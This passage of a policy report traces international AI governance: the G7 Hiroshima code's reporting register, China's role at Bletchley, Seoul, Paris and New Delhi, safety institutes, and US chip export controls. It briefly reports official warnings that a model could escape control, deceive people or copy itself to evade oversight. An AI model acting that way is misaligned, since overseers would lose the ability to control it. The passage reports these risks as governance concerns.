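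Organisations answer questions based on the 11 actions, including how they assess risks and report incidents. The OECD publishes the answers in full but does not check them, and it warns that taking part does not certify compliance with the code. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* (2025) announced the first 19 reports in April 2025, and six more followed that year. A revised questionnaire came out on 2 June 2026, and the OECD (2026) invites organisations to update their reports annually.

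The OECD's public register contained 60 reports by 19 November 2026.

| Country of the organisation | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| United States | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| France | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| India | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Denmark, Israel and Luxembourg | 2 | 1 | 3 |

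No Chinese or Russian developer has filed a report. Five G7 countries account for 50 of the 60 reports, while Britain and Italy have none, even though Italy held the presidency when the G7 designed the scheme. India's Infosys is the only organisation from a developing country to report, and no organisation in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia has done so. The Friends Group has spread the Hiroshima texts among governments, but has so far brought in few companies from the new countries.

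Among frontier developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years. Google apparently did too, since two unnamed American entries seem to be its reports. Amazon reported only in 2025. Neither Meta nor Mistral, France's best-known developer, appears. Several other participants are far from the frontier, including a preparatory school in South Korea and RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. The total of sixty reports therefore overstates how broadly they cover advanced AI.

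A Chinese company could probably take part, since the OECD describes the scheme as open to developers, deployers and providers of advanced AI, and doesn't mention their nationality or whether their governments belong to the Friends Group. But a Chinese developer would gain little by publishing its safety practices under a code written by the G7, and might displease its own government. Whatever the reason for their absence, the scheme provides no information about developers in China, the main rival of the United States. A Chinese company's report would be limited evidence because it would be unverified, but the American reports are also unverified.

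### Did other countries have any say in the text?

The main criticism of the Hiroshima Process is that seven rich states and the European Union wrote the rules, and everyone else could only endorse them. The order of events supports this. The leaders approved the code on the same day they told ministers to consult developing economies about the wider framework. In December, ministers planned outreach to partner governments "to broaden support" for the two texts, rather than to ask how to change them. The Friends Group began five months later.

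India and Indonesia attended the Takasaki meeting, and ministers thanked "numerous stakeholders around the globe" for taking part in consultations. Neither fact shows that a government outside the G7 changed the text of the code. The G7 called the code a "living document" and promised to update it after inclusive consultations. Later members of the Friends Group could in principle have used that promise to seek changes to the text. But the 2026 revision concerned the questionnaire, and the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* is still built around the code's 11 actions.

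Supporters of the process argue that only a small group could have agreed on a text quickly. The G7's ministers wrote in December 2023 that the process "shows that democracies can act quickly". The code was finished five months after the first mandate, which is fast for diplomacy. A negotiation that included China and Russia would very likely have taken longer or removed the passages on human rights and democracy.

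This defence has two weaknesses. The G7 was fast partly because most of the content already existed in the American company commitments. The same governments took more than a year to create something new, a way of monitoring the code. Speed also explains only why the G7 wrote the first draft without other countries. No deadline in 2024 or 2025 prevented the G7 from asking the Friends Group for amendments.

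The criticism is therefore largely right about procedure, but it is harder to say how much the procedure affected the content. Most of the actions are technical precautions that few governments would oppose, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or guarding its weights. Poorer countries might have asked for more on access to computing power, training and AI in their own languages. Under the ninth action, developers should support digital literacy and the UN's development goals, but there is nothing in the code about sharing computing power. The Friends Group has since taken up part of this agenda, and about half of its 2026 plan concerns skills and the use of AI. New members have gained some influence over what the group does, but not over the code.

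### From Kananaskis to Evian

The G7 leaders soon moved on to other aspects of AI. The G7 Research Group, a University of Toronto team that tracks summit promises, counts six AI commitments at Hiroshima in 2023, 25 at Apulia in Italy in 2024 and 47 at Kananaskis in Canada in 2025. Although the number of commitments grew, governance had only a small place in the AI agenda at Kananaskis. The leaders' statement on "AI for prosperity" centred on a plan to help small and medium-sized firms adopt the technology. The leaders mentioned the Hiroshima Process only in passing, as a source of tools that could increase trust in AI and so encourage its use.

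G7 members have mostly kept their Kananaskis commitments on AI, quantum and digital technology. The G7 Research Group (2026) puts average compliance at 91%. Most governments want to help firms adopt AI anyway, so the high score is weak evidence that they would also accept limits on AI.

Three days before the next G7 summit, at Evian in France in June 2026, the United States cited national security and barred all non-Americans from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had to suspend them for every customer. Canada, Japan and the European members had helped write the Hiroshima code, but belonging to the G7 did not protect their access to the models. Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called in response for "unhindered access to AI" and a wider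 choice of suppliers.

On the last day of the summit, 17 June, the leaders held a working lunch with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that AI companies from every G7 country and India attended. According to *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026), the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models. A month later, Bitter still described the scheme only as a reported initiative.

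The leaders were more cautious in writing. In their statement on the economy, the G7 leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to keep discussing the opportunities and risks of frontier AI, and cybersecurity experts to share more information. They did not mention the Hiroshima Process. Egypt, Kenya and South Korea, the summit's partner countries, supported the statement, which reflected a discussion "between G7 members". As in the Friends Group, to which all three belong, their role was to support a text that the G7 had written.

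China did not participate in the summit. The leaders urged countries with large trade surpluses to change their policies, which Euronews (2026) noted was a reference to China. During the summit, China called for a new international organisation on AI. Bitter concluded that the G7 had become the main forum for advanced economies and the most powerful AI companies, but one that "excludes China altogether", which leaves its claim to universal legitimacy in doubt.

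The plan to share US AI models with G7 countries would probably make that exclusion harder to reverse. Broader access would let G7 countries build stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. A Chinese developer could file a Hiroshima report without undermining the code's purpose, but the United States could hardly offer China access to models that its allies want partly for protection against China.

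## What did inviting China to the Bletchley Park summit achieve, and did it last?

The invitation led China to sign the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the dangers of frontier AI that the United States also signed, and to take part in an international scientific report on AI safety. China was not part of the plan for governments to test new models, which ten countries and the European Union agreed to the next day. The scientific report has lasted, but of the three later summits, only New Delhi in 2026 ended with a text that both China and the United States signed.

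### The argument over the invitation

The British summit was the easiest for China to enter of the three forums that the White House named in July 2023, because its host could invite whoever it liked. The Global Partnership on AI had written conditions for joining, and the G7 had a fixed membership. James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, confirmed in September 2023 that Britain had invited China. He argued that Britain could not protect its public from AI risks "if we exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech", according to HuffPost UK. He presented the invitation as part of a wider policy of protecting British institutions, aligning with partners and engaging with China where this served the national interest.

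The timing was awkward because news had broken a week earlier that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing. He denied the allegations, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2025. Some Conservative MPs were demanding that the government formally classify China as a "threat", but Prime Minister Rishi Sunak would only call it an "epoch-defining challenge". Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, wanted China kept out because it was not part of the "free world", and said that engaging with it "only makes us look weak".

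Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, attacked the invitation in a letter on 26 October, six days before the summit. *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* (2023) quotes her argument that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". She thought the guest list should have been guided by Oliver Dowden's 2020 order to remove equipment made by Huawei, a Chinese company, from Britain's 5G networks. She also argued that no reasonable person expected China to keep to anything agreed at such a summit, given its "cavalier attitude to international law", according to LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak* (2023).

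Sunak defended the invitation the same day in a speech at the Royal Society. He said there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers, but admitted he could not be certain China would come. Dowden, by then deputy prime minister, said Beijing had accepted but ministers would wait to see who turned up.

Although Conservative MP Bob Seely had pushed for a tougher policy on China, he told the Independent that the invitation was "broadly good news" (Forrest and Devlin, 2023, *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China*). He saw a risk that China would learn what others were doing and then go its own way, but thought it would be worse to exclude China before discussions had begun.

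Britain also had motives that ministers stressed less. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) pointed to Britain's ambition to lead on AI regulation and to China's experience of writing detailed AI rules. Several G7 leaders were expected to stay away, so a Chinese delegation would also make the summit more significant. But China seemed to be leaving itself room to withdraw, because the United States had tightened its export controls on advanced AI chips on 17 October.

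The government responded to its critics by inviting China to only part of the summit. Forrest and Devlin reported that Chinese officials would attend the first day but not the second, which was for like-minded countries. As the summit opened, Dowden likewise said on television that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions. This arrangement met the security objection better than Truss and Duncan Smith acknowledged. Their strongest worry was about sharing sensitive technology, and a government can discuss risks with a rival without showing it how to test for them.

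### Who attended on each day

The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names 27 governments besides the host. Of the seven G20 countries missing from the White House list in July, China, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye are on this one, but Argentina, Russia and South Africa are not. From China, the list also includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent, and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety.

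On 1 November, Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening plenary, sharing a stage with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. He called for international cooperation on AI safety, and the Chinese delegation urged more representation for developing countries, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*. Wu also defended the open release of AI models and said that all nations had the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, took this as an allusion to the American chip controls, according to *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023).

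Delegates then split into eight roundtables. Four dealt with risks: misuse, sudden jumps in capability, loss of human control, and harm to society through disrupted elections, bias or crime. The other four covered what companies, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do.

Attendance on the second day is harder to establish. The official programme, also published as the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists two simultaneous meetings. Sunak convened a small group of governments, companies and experts, while Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, met her international counterparts to agree next steps. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI safety summit* (2023) listed participants in Sunak's first session, including the United States, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Australia and the UN, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining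 online. China was not on that list, and Wu did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph.

Yet the plan to confine China to the first day did not hold completely. Wu attended on 2 November, his ministry said the next day, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*. The ministry told journalists to ask the British why he had not appeared in public. Reuters described the event as a top-level ministerial meeting, while *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) refers to his presence at the closed-door meeting of government leaders. A British spokesperson declined to discuss individual countries, so it is not certain which of the two meetings Wu joined. Donelan's meeting seems at least as likely as the leaders' meeting, because it was for ministers from the participating countries.

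### What China signed

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They included 18 of the 20 countries that the United States had consulted in July, all except Mexico and New Zealand. The other ten signatories were the United States itself, China, Indonesia, Ireland, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine. Sunak told the closing press conference that every nation at the summit had signed (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). New Zealand may be an exception, since it was on the list of confirmed attendees but joined the Declaration only in October 2024.

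*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) opens with the benefits of AI and familiar concerns such as bias and privacy. Its distinctive passage is on frontier AI, a term the signatories extend to some narrower systems with dangerous abilities. They warn that people could deliberately misuse a model, or that a model could escape control because it does not follow human intentions. They are especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and recognise a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

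The governments planned to identify shared risks and build a scientific understanding of them. Each country would develop its own policies according to those risks, collaborating "as appropriate" and accepting that approaches may differ. The governments also agreed that companies at the frontier have a "particularly strong responsibility" for ensuring safety, including through testing. They resolved to support an inclusive research network on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024.

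The Bletchley Declaration is not enforceable, which made it easy for China to sign. It sets no deadline for national policies, no level of risk at which a developer must stop, and no duty to report an accident. It also mentions human rights several times but, unlike the G7's code, does not mention democracy. That omission may have helped, although China had already accepted a mention of democratic values in the G20.

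The Declaration is more valuable as a record of what governments believed. By signing it, the Chinese government recognised much the same dangers as the American companies had in July, and accepted that they were urgent and "best addressed through international cooperation". Chinese officials and scientists could then discuss catastrophic risk at home and abroad as a subject their government had recognised.

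Some participants wanted to go much further. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records suggestions that developers should have to prove a model safe before releasing it, that governments should test models during training, and that AI in critical infrastructure should have an infallible off-switch. Several participants thought the voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. British officials did not name who supported each idea, so it is impossible to tell whether China backed any of them. The participants left these ideas for later summits.

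### The testing agreement that China did not join

On 2 November, the G7 countries, Australia, South Korea, Singapore and the European Union agreed with leading AI companies to collaborate on testing the next generation of models. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and France's Mistral, but no Chinese developer, even though Alibaba and Tencent were on the summit's guest list.

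According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments would ensure that outside evaluators tested frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release, for threats to national security, public safety and society. Governments would also build their own expertise, exchange staff, work towards shared methods and, where safe, share results with other countries where a model would be used. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Sunak said companies should not "mark their own homework". The agreement was only a plan, and what each government did would depend on its circumstances.

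Neither side has properly explained why China was not part of the testing agreement. The Chinese ministry declined to tell Reuters why China had not agreed to the proposal, and Britain declined to say why China was missing from the senior meeting. There is no public record of an offer to China. It seems more likely that China was excluded than that it refused, since the governments in the agreement agreed to work with others that had "aligned interests", and Sunak described the participants as "like-minded governments and AI companies".

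Besides China, seventeen signatories of the Bletchley Declaration were outside the testing agreement, including India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, all of which the United States had consulted in July. China's absence matters more than most because it had, or would soon have, a company with frontier AI models to test, and few of the others did.

There are good practical reasons to limit testing to allies. An evaluator who checks whether a model can help with a cyberattack learns something about how to make it do so, and may need access to a company's unreleased product. The United States would have been reluctant to share that knowledge or access with China, and China would probably have been just as reluctant to open its own models. But allies cannot find out whether a Chinese model is dangerous through an agreement among themselves.

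### From Seoul to New Delhi

Three more summits followed Bletchley. The table lists the broadest text that each one produced.

| Summit | Main text | Signatories | United States | United Kingdom | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Attended, signed | Hosted, signed | Attended, signed | Absent, did not sign |
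| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Attended, signed | Co-hosted, signed | Attended, did not sign | Absent, did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Attended, did not sign | Attended, did not sign | Attended, signed | Apparently absent, did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 88 countries and international organisations | Attended, signed | Attended, signed | Attended, signed | Attended, reportedly signed |

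#### Seoul

South Korea and Britain kept Bletchley's two levels at the Seoul summit in May 2024. On 21 May, leaders met online and adopted the Seoul Declaration. Its signatories were the same ten countries and the EU that had made the testing agreement, and they committed themselves, among other things, to promoting democratic values. The organisers invited China only to the ministers' meeting in Seoul on the second day, as CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* explains.

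The ministers' statement is more specific about danger than the Bletchley Declaration. Its text appears in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ministers planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to have proposals ready before the next summit. They gave two examples of severe risk: a model might meaningfully help a terrorist group or other non-state actor make chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

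China took part in the discussion in Seoul but did not sign the statement. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 20 participating governments, and all the others signed. Eight countries not on the list also signed. Like China, Brazil and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but did not sign in Seoul, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories.

Beijing does not seem to have published a reason. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* noted only that China had "engaged in today's discussions" and that the government looked forward to more. The ministers' statement suggests some possible reasons. Ministers recognised their role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of models developed in their countries, and assigned much of the work to AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that test advanced models. China had no such institute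 at the time, and may not have wanted foreign governments to take an interest in how outsiders evaluated its companies. It also objected more broadly to forums led by Western states. An objection to the phrase "democratic values" is a less convincing explanation, because ministers left it out of their own statement.

The Paris summit produced no agreed thresholds. France had widened the agenda, and its officials told CSIS that safety would be one of five topics. China therefore had fewer reasons to hesitate over the summit's statement.

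#### Paris

In February 2025, the positions were reversed, with China signing the final statement and the United States and Britain refusing. Law Gazette counted 60 national governments as signatories, plus the EU and the African Union, while HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* put the total at 64. The signatories called for AI that was inclusive, open, ethical and safe. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing told the summit that China was willing to work with others on security and share its achievements, to build "a community with a shared future for mankind", according to RTHK (2025).

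The United States never formally explained its refusal. The best evidence of its reasons is Vice President JD Vance's speech to the summit. He said the Trump administration wanted to avoid an "overly precautionary regulatory regime". He also warned other countries against cheap technology from authoritarian states, saying that such partnerships meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", DW reported. It is therefore hard to tell how much the refusal came from the administration's dislike of regulation and how much from its rivalry with China, or whether any change to the text would have persuaded it to sign.

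Explaining Britain's refusal to sign, a government spokesperson told the BBC that the statement lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Vance's complaint, by contrast, was that governments were inclined to do too much. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it difficult to identify exactly what the British government disagreed with.

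Answering a question from the House of Lords five months later, Twycross (2025, *Baroness Twycross to Lord Effingham*) repeated the original explanation almost word for word. She added that Britain had agreed with much of the statement and had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. This reason is plausible, since the statement contained little about the risks that Britain had made central at Bletchley. But the American decision probably also played a part, given how closely the two countries had worked on AI safety.

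#### New Delhi

The summit in India in February 2026 had the broadest participation of the four. The United States, Britain and China all endorsed its declaration, which dealt more with access to AI, skills and economic development than with dangerous capabilities. The initiatives attached to it were voluntary. The declaration imposed so little that the United States could endorse it while the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that the Trump administration totally rejected global governance of AI.

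A change of government explains much of the American record. The United States signed at Bletchley and in Seoul under Biden, then refused in Paris and signed in New Delhi under Trump. China, by contrast, declined only the text with the most detail on how governments should identify and test for severe risks. The number of signatures tripled between 2023 and 2026, but agreement on frontier safety did not grow with it.

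### Chinese and Emirati companies in Seoul

The Chinese government did not sign in Seoul, but a Chinese company did. On 21 May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Most were American, but they also included Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. This widened participation beyond the commitments of July 2023, which only American companies had made.

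The promises were also more demanding in one way than the July 2023 commitments, which did not set a point at which a company would stop developing or deploying a model. Each company agreed to publish a framework for measuring the risks of its frontier models and to explain when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable". If it could not keep risks below that level, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

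Companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments where appropriate. No outside body can require a company to set strict thresholds or check that it stops when it should. Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, welcomed the responsibility and spoke of aligning AI "with human values and ethical standards", but Zhipu's commitment could be only as strong as the framework it eventually wrote.

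Four more companies joined in February 2025, days before the Paris summit. Two were Chinese (MiniMax and 01.ai) and two were American (Nvidia and Magic). MLex (2025) reported that this raised the total to 20, of which three were Chinese. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the additions. Alibaba and Tencent, which had both been on the Bletchley guest list, had still not joined, and neither had DeepSeek, whose model had caused Nvidia's share price to fall a few weeks earlier.

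The companies had promised to publish their frameworks before the Paris summit. G42 and most of the large American developers did so. None of the three Chinese signatories seems to have met the deadline, though MiniMax and 01.ai had only just signed. Some Western signatories missed it too. The commitments show that Chinese companies could agree to the same text as their American competitors, which was uncertain in 2023, but they are weak evidence that the companies applied the same precautions.

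### The international safety report

Bletchley's most lasting result is a scientific assessment, now called the International AI Safety Report. Sunak modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which the founders of the Global Partnership on AI had also taken as their model. The countries at Bletchley agreed to support an independent and inclusive report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

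The arrangement gives governments a limited role. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the writing group. Academics write the text, and the participating countries nominate experts to an advisory panel that comments on it. Sunak said at the end of the summit that every country had committed to nominate experts. An interim version appeared just before the Seoul summit. By then 30 countries, the EU and the UN were taking part, according to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit day 1 and 2 programme*. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and a second in February 2026.

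China has had a nominee on the panel from the start and was still contributing in 2026, despite having refused to sign in Seoul. The United States, Britain's closest partner at Bletchley, took part in the first edition but reportedly withheld its support from the second.

The International AI Safety Report has probably lasted because it requires little of governments. It assesses existing research, so China does not have to let anyone inspect an unreleased model, and a nominee's comments do not bind the state. For the same reason, the report may miss a dangerous capability that a company in Beijing or San Francisco finds but does not publish. Still, it has given governments that disagree about policy a common account of the evidence, which they lacked before 2023.

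### The network of institutes, and China's counterpart

The testing agreement led to separate cooperation between AI safety institutes. Britain and the United States announced the first institutes around the time of Bletchley. By May 2024, Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced their own, and the European Commission had suggested that its AI Office would do the same job, according to CSIS. The ten countries and the EU that had agreed on testing in 2023 then signed a statement of intent in Seoul to link these bodies in an international network.

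Under the statement, the institutes might share information about models' capabilities and risks, monitor incidents, create tests together and make their technical methods compatible. Its signatories wanted a network "among key partners", and mentioned both openness and research security. The Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* reported that the United States planned to bring the institutes together in San Francisco later that year. The meeting took place in November 2024, with nine countries and the EU as members of the network. They included Kenya, a developing country that had not signed the statement of intent, but not China, the only country apart from the United States with several developers near the frontier.

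China instead created a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presented itself to foreign governments and researchers around the time of the Paris summit. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to a group of Chinese policy entrepreneurs with strong international connections. After Bletchley and the launch of the British and American institutes, they developed a body that could discuss frontier risks abroad and still fit China's domestic politics, in which safety was a possible priority but came second to economic growth.

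CnAISDA is an association of existing universities and research institutes rather than a new government laboratory. It has mainly represented China in international discussions of AI safety, and does not appear to have a role in testing models before release, as the British institute has had since 2023. The Carnegie Endowment still considers it promising, because it has given more prominence to experts who seem genuinely concerned about catastrophic risks and want common international standards. Foreign institutes that want to compare test methods with China now have an obvious organisation to contact, though it may have little say over what Chinese companies release.

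Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The new names reflect a stronger interest in national security in London and in commercial standards in Washington, and neither shift makes China more likely to join the network.

### Did anyone behave differently?

Truss had predicted that China would not abide by what it agreed at Bletchley. No clear breach has come to light, but the Declaration required little. A government could satisfy most of it by discussing risks, supporting research and coming to the next meeting. China did all three, and it sent a vice premier to Paris after sending a vice minister to Bletchley. Sunak was therefore right that an agreement with China was possible, though Truss could reply that such an easy agreement does not show whether China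 would respect a harder one.

CnAISDA is better evidence of a change, because people in China had to organise and run it. But the invitation doesn't fully explain that change. Foreign institutes gave China a reason to create its own even if Wu had not come to Bletchley, and some Chinese scientists had voiced concern before the summit. On 26 October 2023, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and other Chinese academics joined foreign colleagues in a paper calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Drexel told Henshall that the Chinese academics might have cleared the paper with officials first. He thought that Beijing could be concerned about safety, or could be using safety talks to gain time for its own AI industry. Both may be true, and a signature is not enough to show which motives a state has.

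The invitation did not noticeably soften the rivalry between China and the United States. Washington had tightened its chip controls two weeks before the summit, and China's signing of the summit declaration did not lead it to relax them. Drexel described American policy as "something close to economic war" and doubted that even narrow cooperation would work. American diplomats complained to him that China put its contest with the United States ahead of shared concerns such as climate change and space debris.

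Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative was more hopeful. He noted that the United States and the Soviet Union had cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons under a 1968 treaty, despite poor relations. This is a fair answer to the claim that rivals cannot cooperate on safety, but the nuclear treaty imposed legal obligations and came with international inspections, both of which Bletchley lacked. Trager valued the summits mainly as one channel among several, alongside the G7 and direct talks between the United States and China.

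Inviting China did little of the harm that critics feared. Britain limited the testing agreement to allies, so China gained no access through it to unreleased Western models or their test results. This restriction also limited the benefit of the invitation. The institutes that grew out of Bletchley could examine American models before release, with the companies' consent, but the summit gave them no equivalent access to Chinese models.

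## What has stood in the way of including China?

Since 2022 the United States has tried to slow China's progress in AI by restricting its access to advanced chips, while also discussing AI safety with it. This policy is the hardest obstacle to including China, because the host of a summit cannot change it. Western governments have also feared leaks, doubted that China would keep its promises, and disagreed with it about censorship and rights. Politicians in Washington and London can suffer politically for talking to Beijing. China objects to rules that a few Western governments wrote without it.

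### Export controls and the suspicion of containment

The current American controls began on 7 October 2022. They restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips, goods for supercomputers and equipment for making advanced semiconductors, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*. The United States also gave itself the option to tighten restrictions if a foreign government prevented it from checking how buyers used its exports.

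The 2022 US export rule covered a chip only if it was both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could therefore sell China versions with slower connections. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the connection-speed test, which brought those versions under the controls. It also required licences for more of the countries through which chips might reach China. But Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips in foreign data centres.

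American export policy has since tightened and then loosened. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries that accepted security conditions. The Trump administration soon said it would not enforce the rule. It also issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025), which paused a measure that extended restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies.

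The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made a further concession two months later. The administration agreed to consider sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The conditions in the Federal Register limited shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States, and required the recipient to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

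On 16 November 2026, three days before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the administration tightened the controls again. Data centres outside the United States now need American approval to give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) reported that advanced chips for Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil also need a licence, because buyers there might divert them to China. The rule exempts systems for online retail and social media, so its main target is the training of advanced models. The United States had consulted Singapore and Brazil on the company commitments of July 2023.

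Beijing objected at once, with the Foreign Ministry's spokesperson calling the rule "typical economic coercion" (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 17, 2026*, 2026). The Commerce Ministry accused the United States of departing from a consensus between the two countries' leaders and threatened countermeasures (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

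Neither ministry mentioned safety talks, but China had already linked chip controls to AI governance in 2023. On 18 October, a day after Washington updated its chip rules, Xi announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Chatham House noted that he used it to oppose barriers and "unilateral coercive measures", apparently a reference to the American controls. China also has a practical reason for suspicion. Many proposals for a safety agreement would count or limit the computing power used to train large models, and the United States is trying to deny China that computing power. A limit on large training runs could therefore preserve an American lead, even if that was not the intent.

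The controls have not stopped China from taking part in talks. It signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks after the 2023 tightening, and Xi and Trump went ahead with their meeting in 2026. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two had agreed that September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". But the controls have probably narrowed the subjects on which China will make concessions.

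China's complaint about coercion may be fair, but China also uses trade as leverage. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) describes an unwritten bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting critical minerals. American officials complained that rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly. China had also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire on 27 November, so China could retaliate by letting it lapse.

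### Could safety cooperation leak secrets or help an army?

Governments may have kept China out of the Bletchley testing agreement because testers learn how to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. The most careful account of this danger and others is *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, including Robert Trager and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international safety report. They warn that joint research could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal other national secrets, or give one side a chance to sabotage the other's systems.

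The first two risks arise because safety and capability are hard to separate. For example, developers use human ratings of a model's answers to make it safer, but this also makes it more useful, including to an army. The third risk is most serious in cybersecurity, where a government might have to describe its own power grid or networks to find out whether a model could attack them.

Bucknall and colleagues then applied the four risks to areas in which governments or researchers had already proposed cooperation.

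| Area | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI | Confirming how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's security, or one side builds in a way to fake compliance |
| Shared protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | A government pushes standards that favour its own companies |
| Shared infrastructure | An international computing cluster for safety research | One side misuses the computers or tampers with them |
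| Evaluations | Joint tests of a model's ability to attack networks | A rival learns techniques that improve its own models |

They judged verification research and shared protocols to be easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations. The danger also varies between types of evaluation. Testing whether a model invents facts or gives biased answers reveals little of military value.

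Selective cooperation has some historical precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Few AI safety techniques can be shared without revealing details of the system they protect. A common definition of an incident can be, and a standard for guarding model weights might be, provided that each side keeps its own security arrangements secret.

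Researchers have meanwhile continued to cooperate. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the main foreign partner of American authors on AI safety papers. Microsoft's research lab in Beijing, which opened in 1998, helped China's technology industry, but in 2015 it also produced a method for training very deep networks, which developers everywhere adopted. Both sides can cite the lab, because knowledge reached a rival and the United States benefited from the work.

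The fear of leaks justifies keeping China out of some joint tests, but not out of a forum altogether. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) makes a case for talks that does not depend on sharing frontier models with China.

### Trust, and the lack of ways to check

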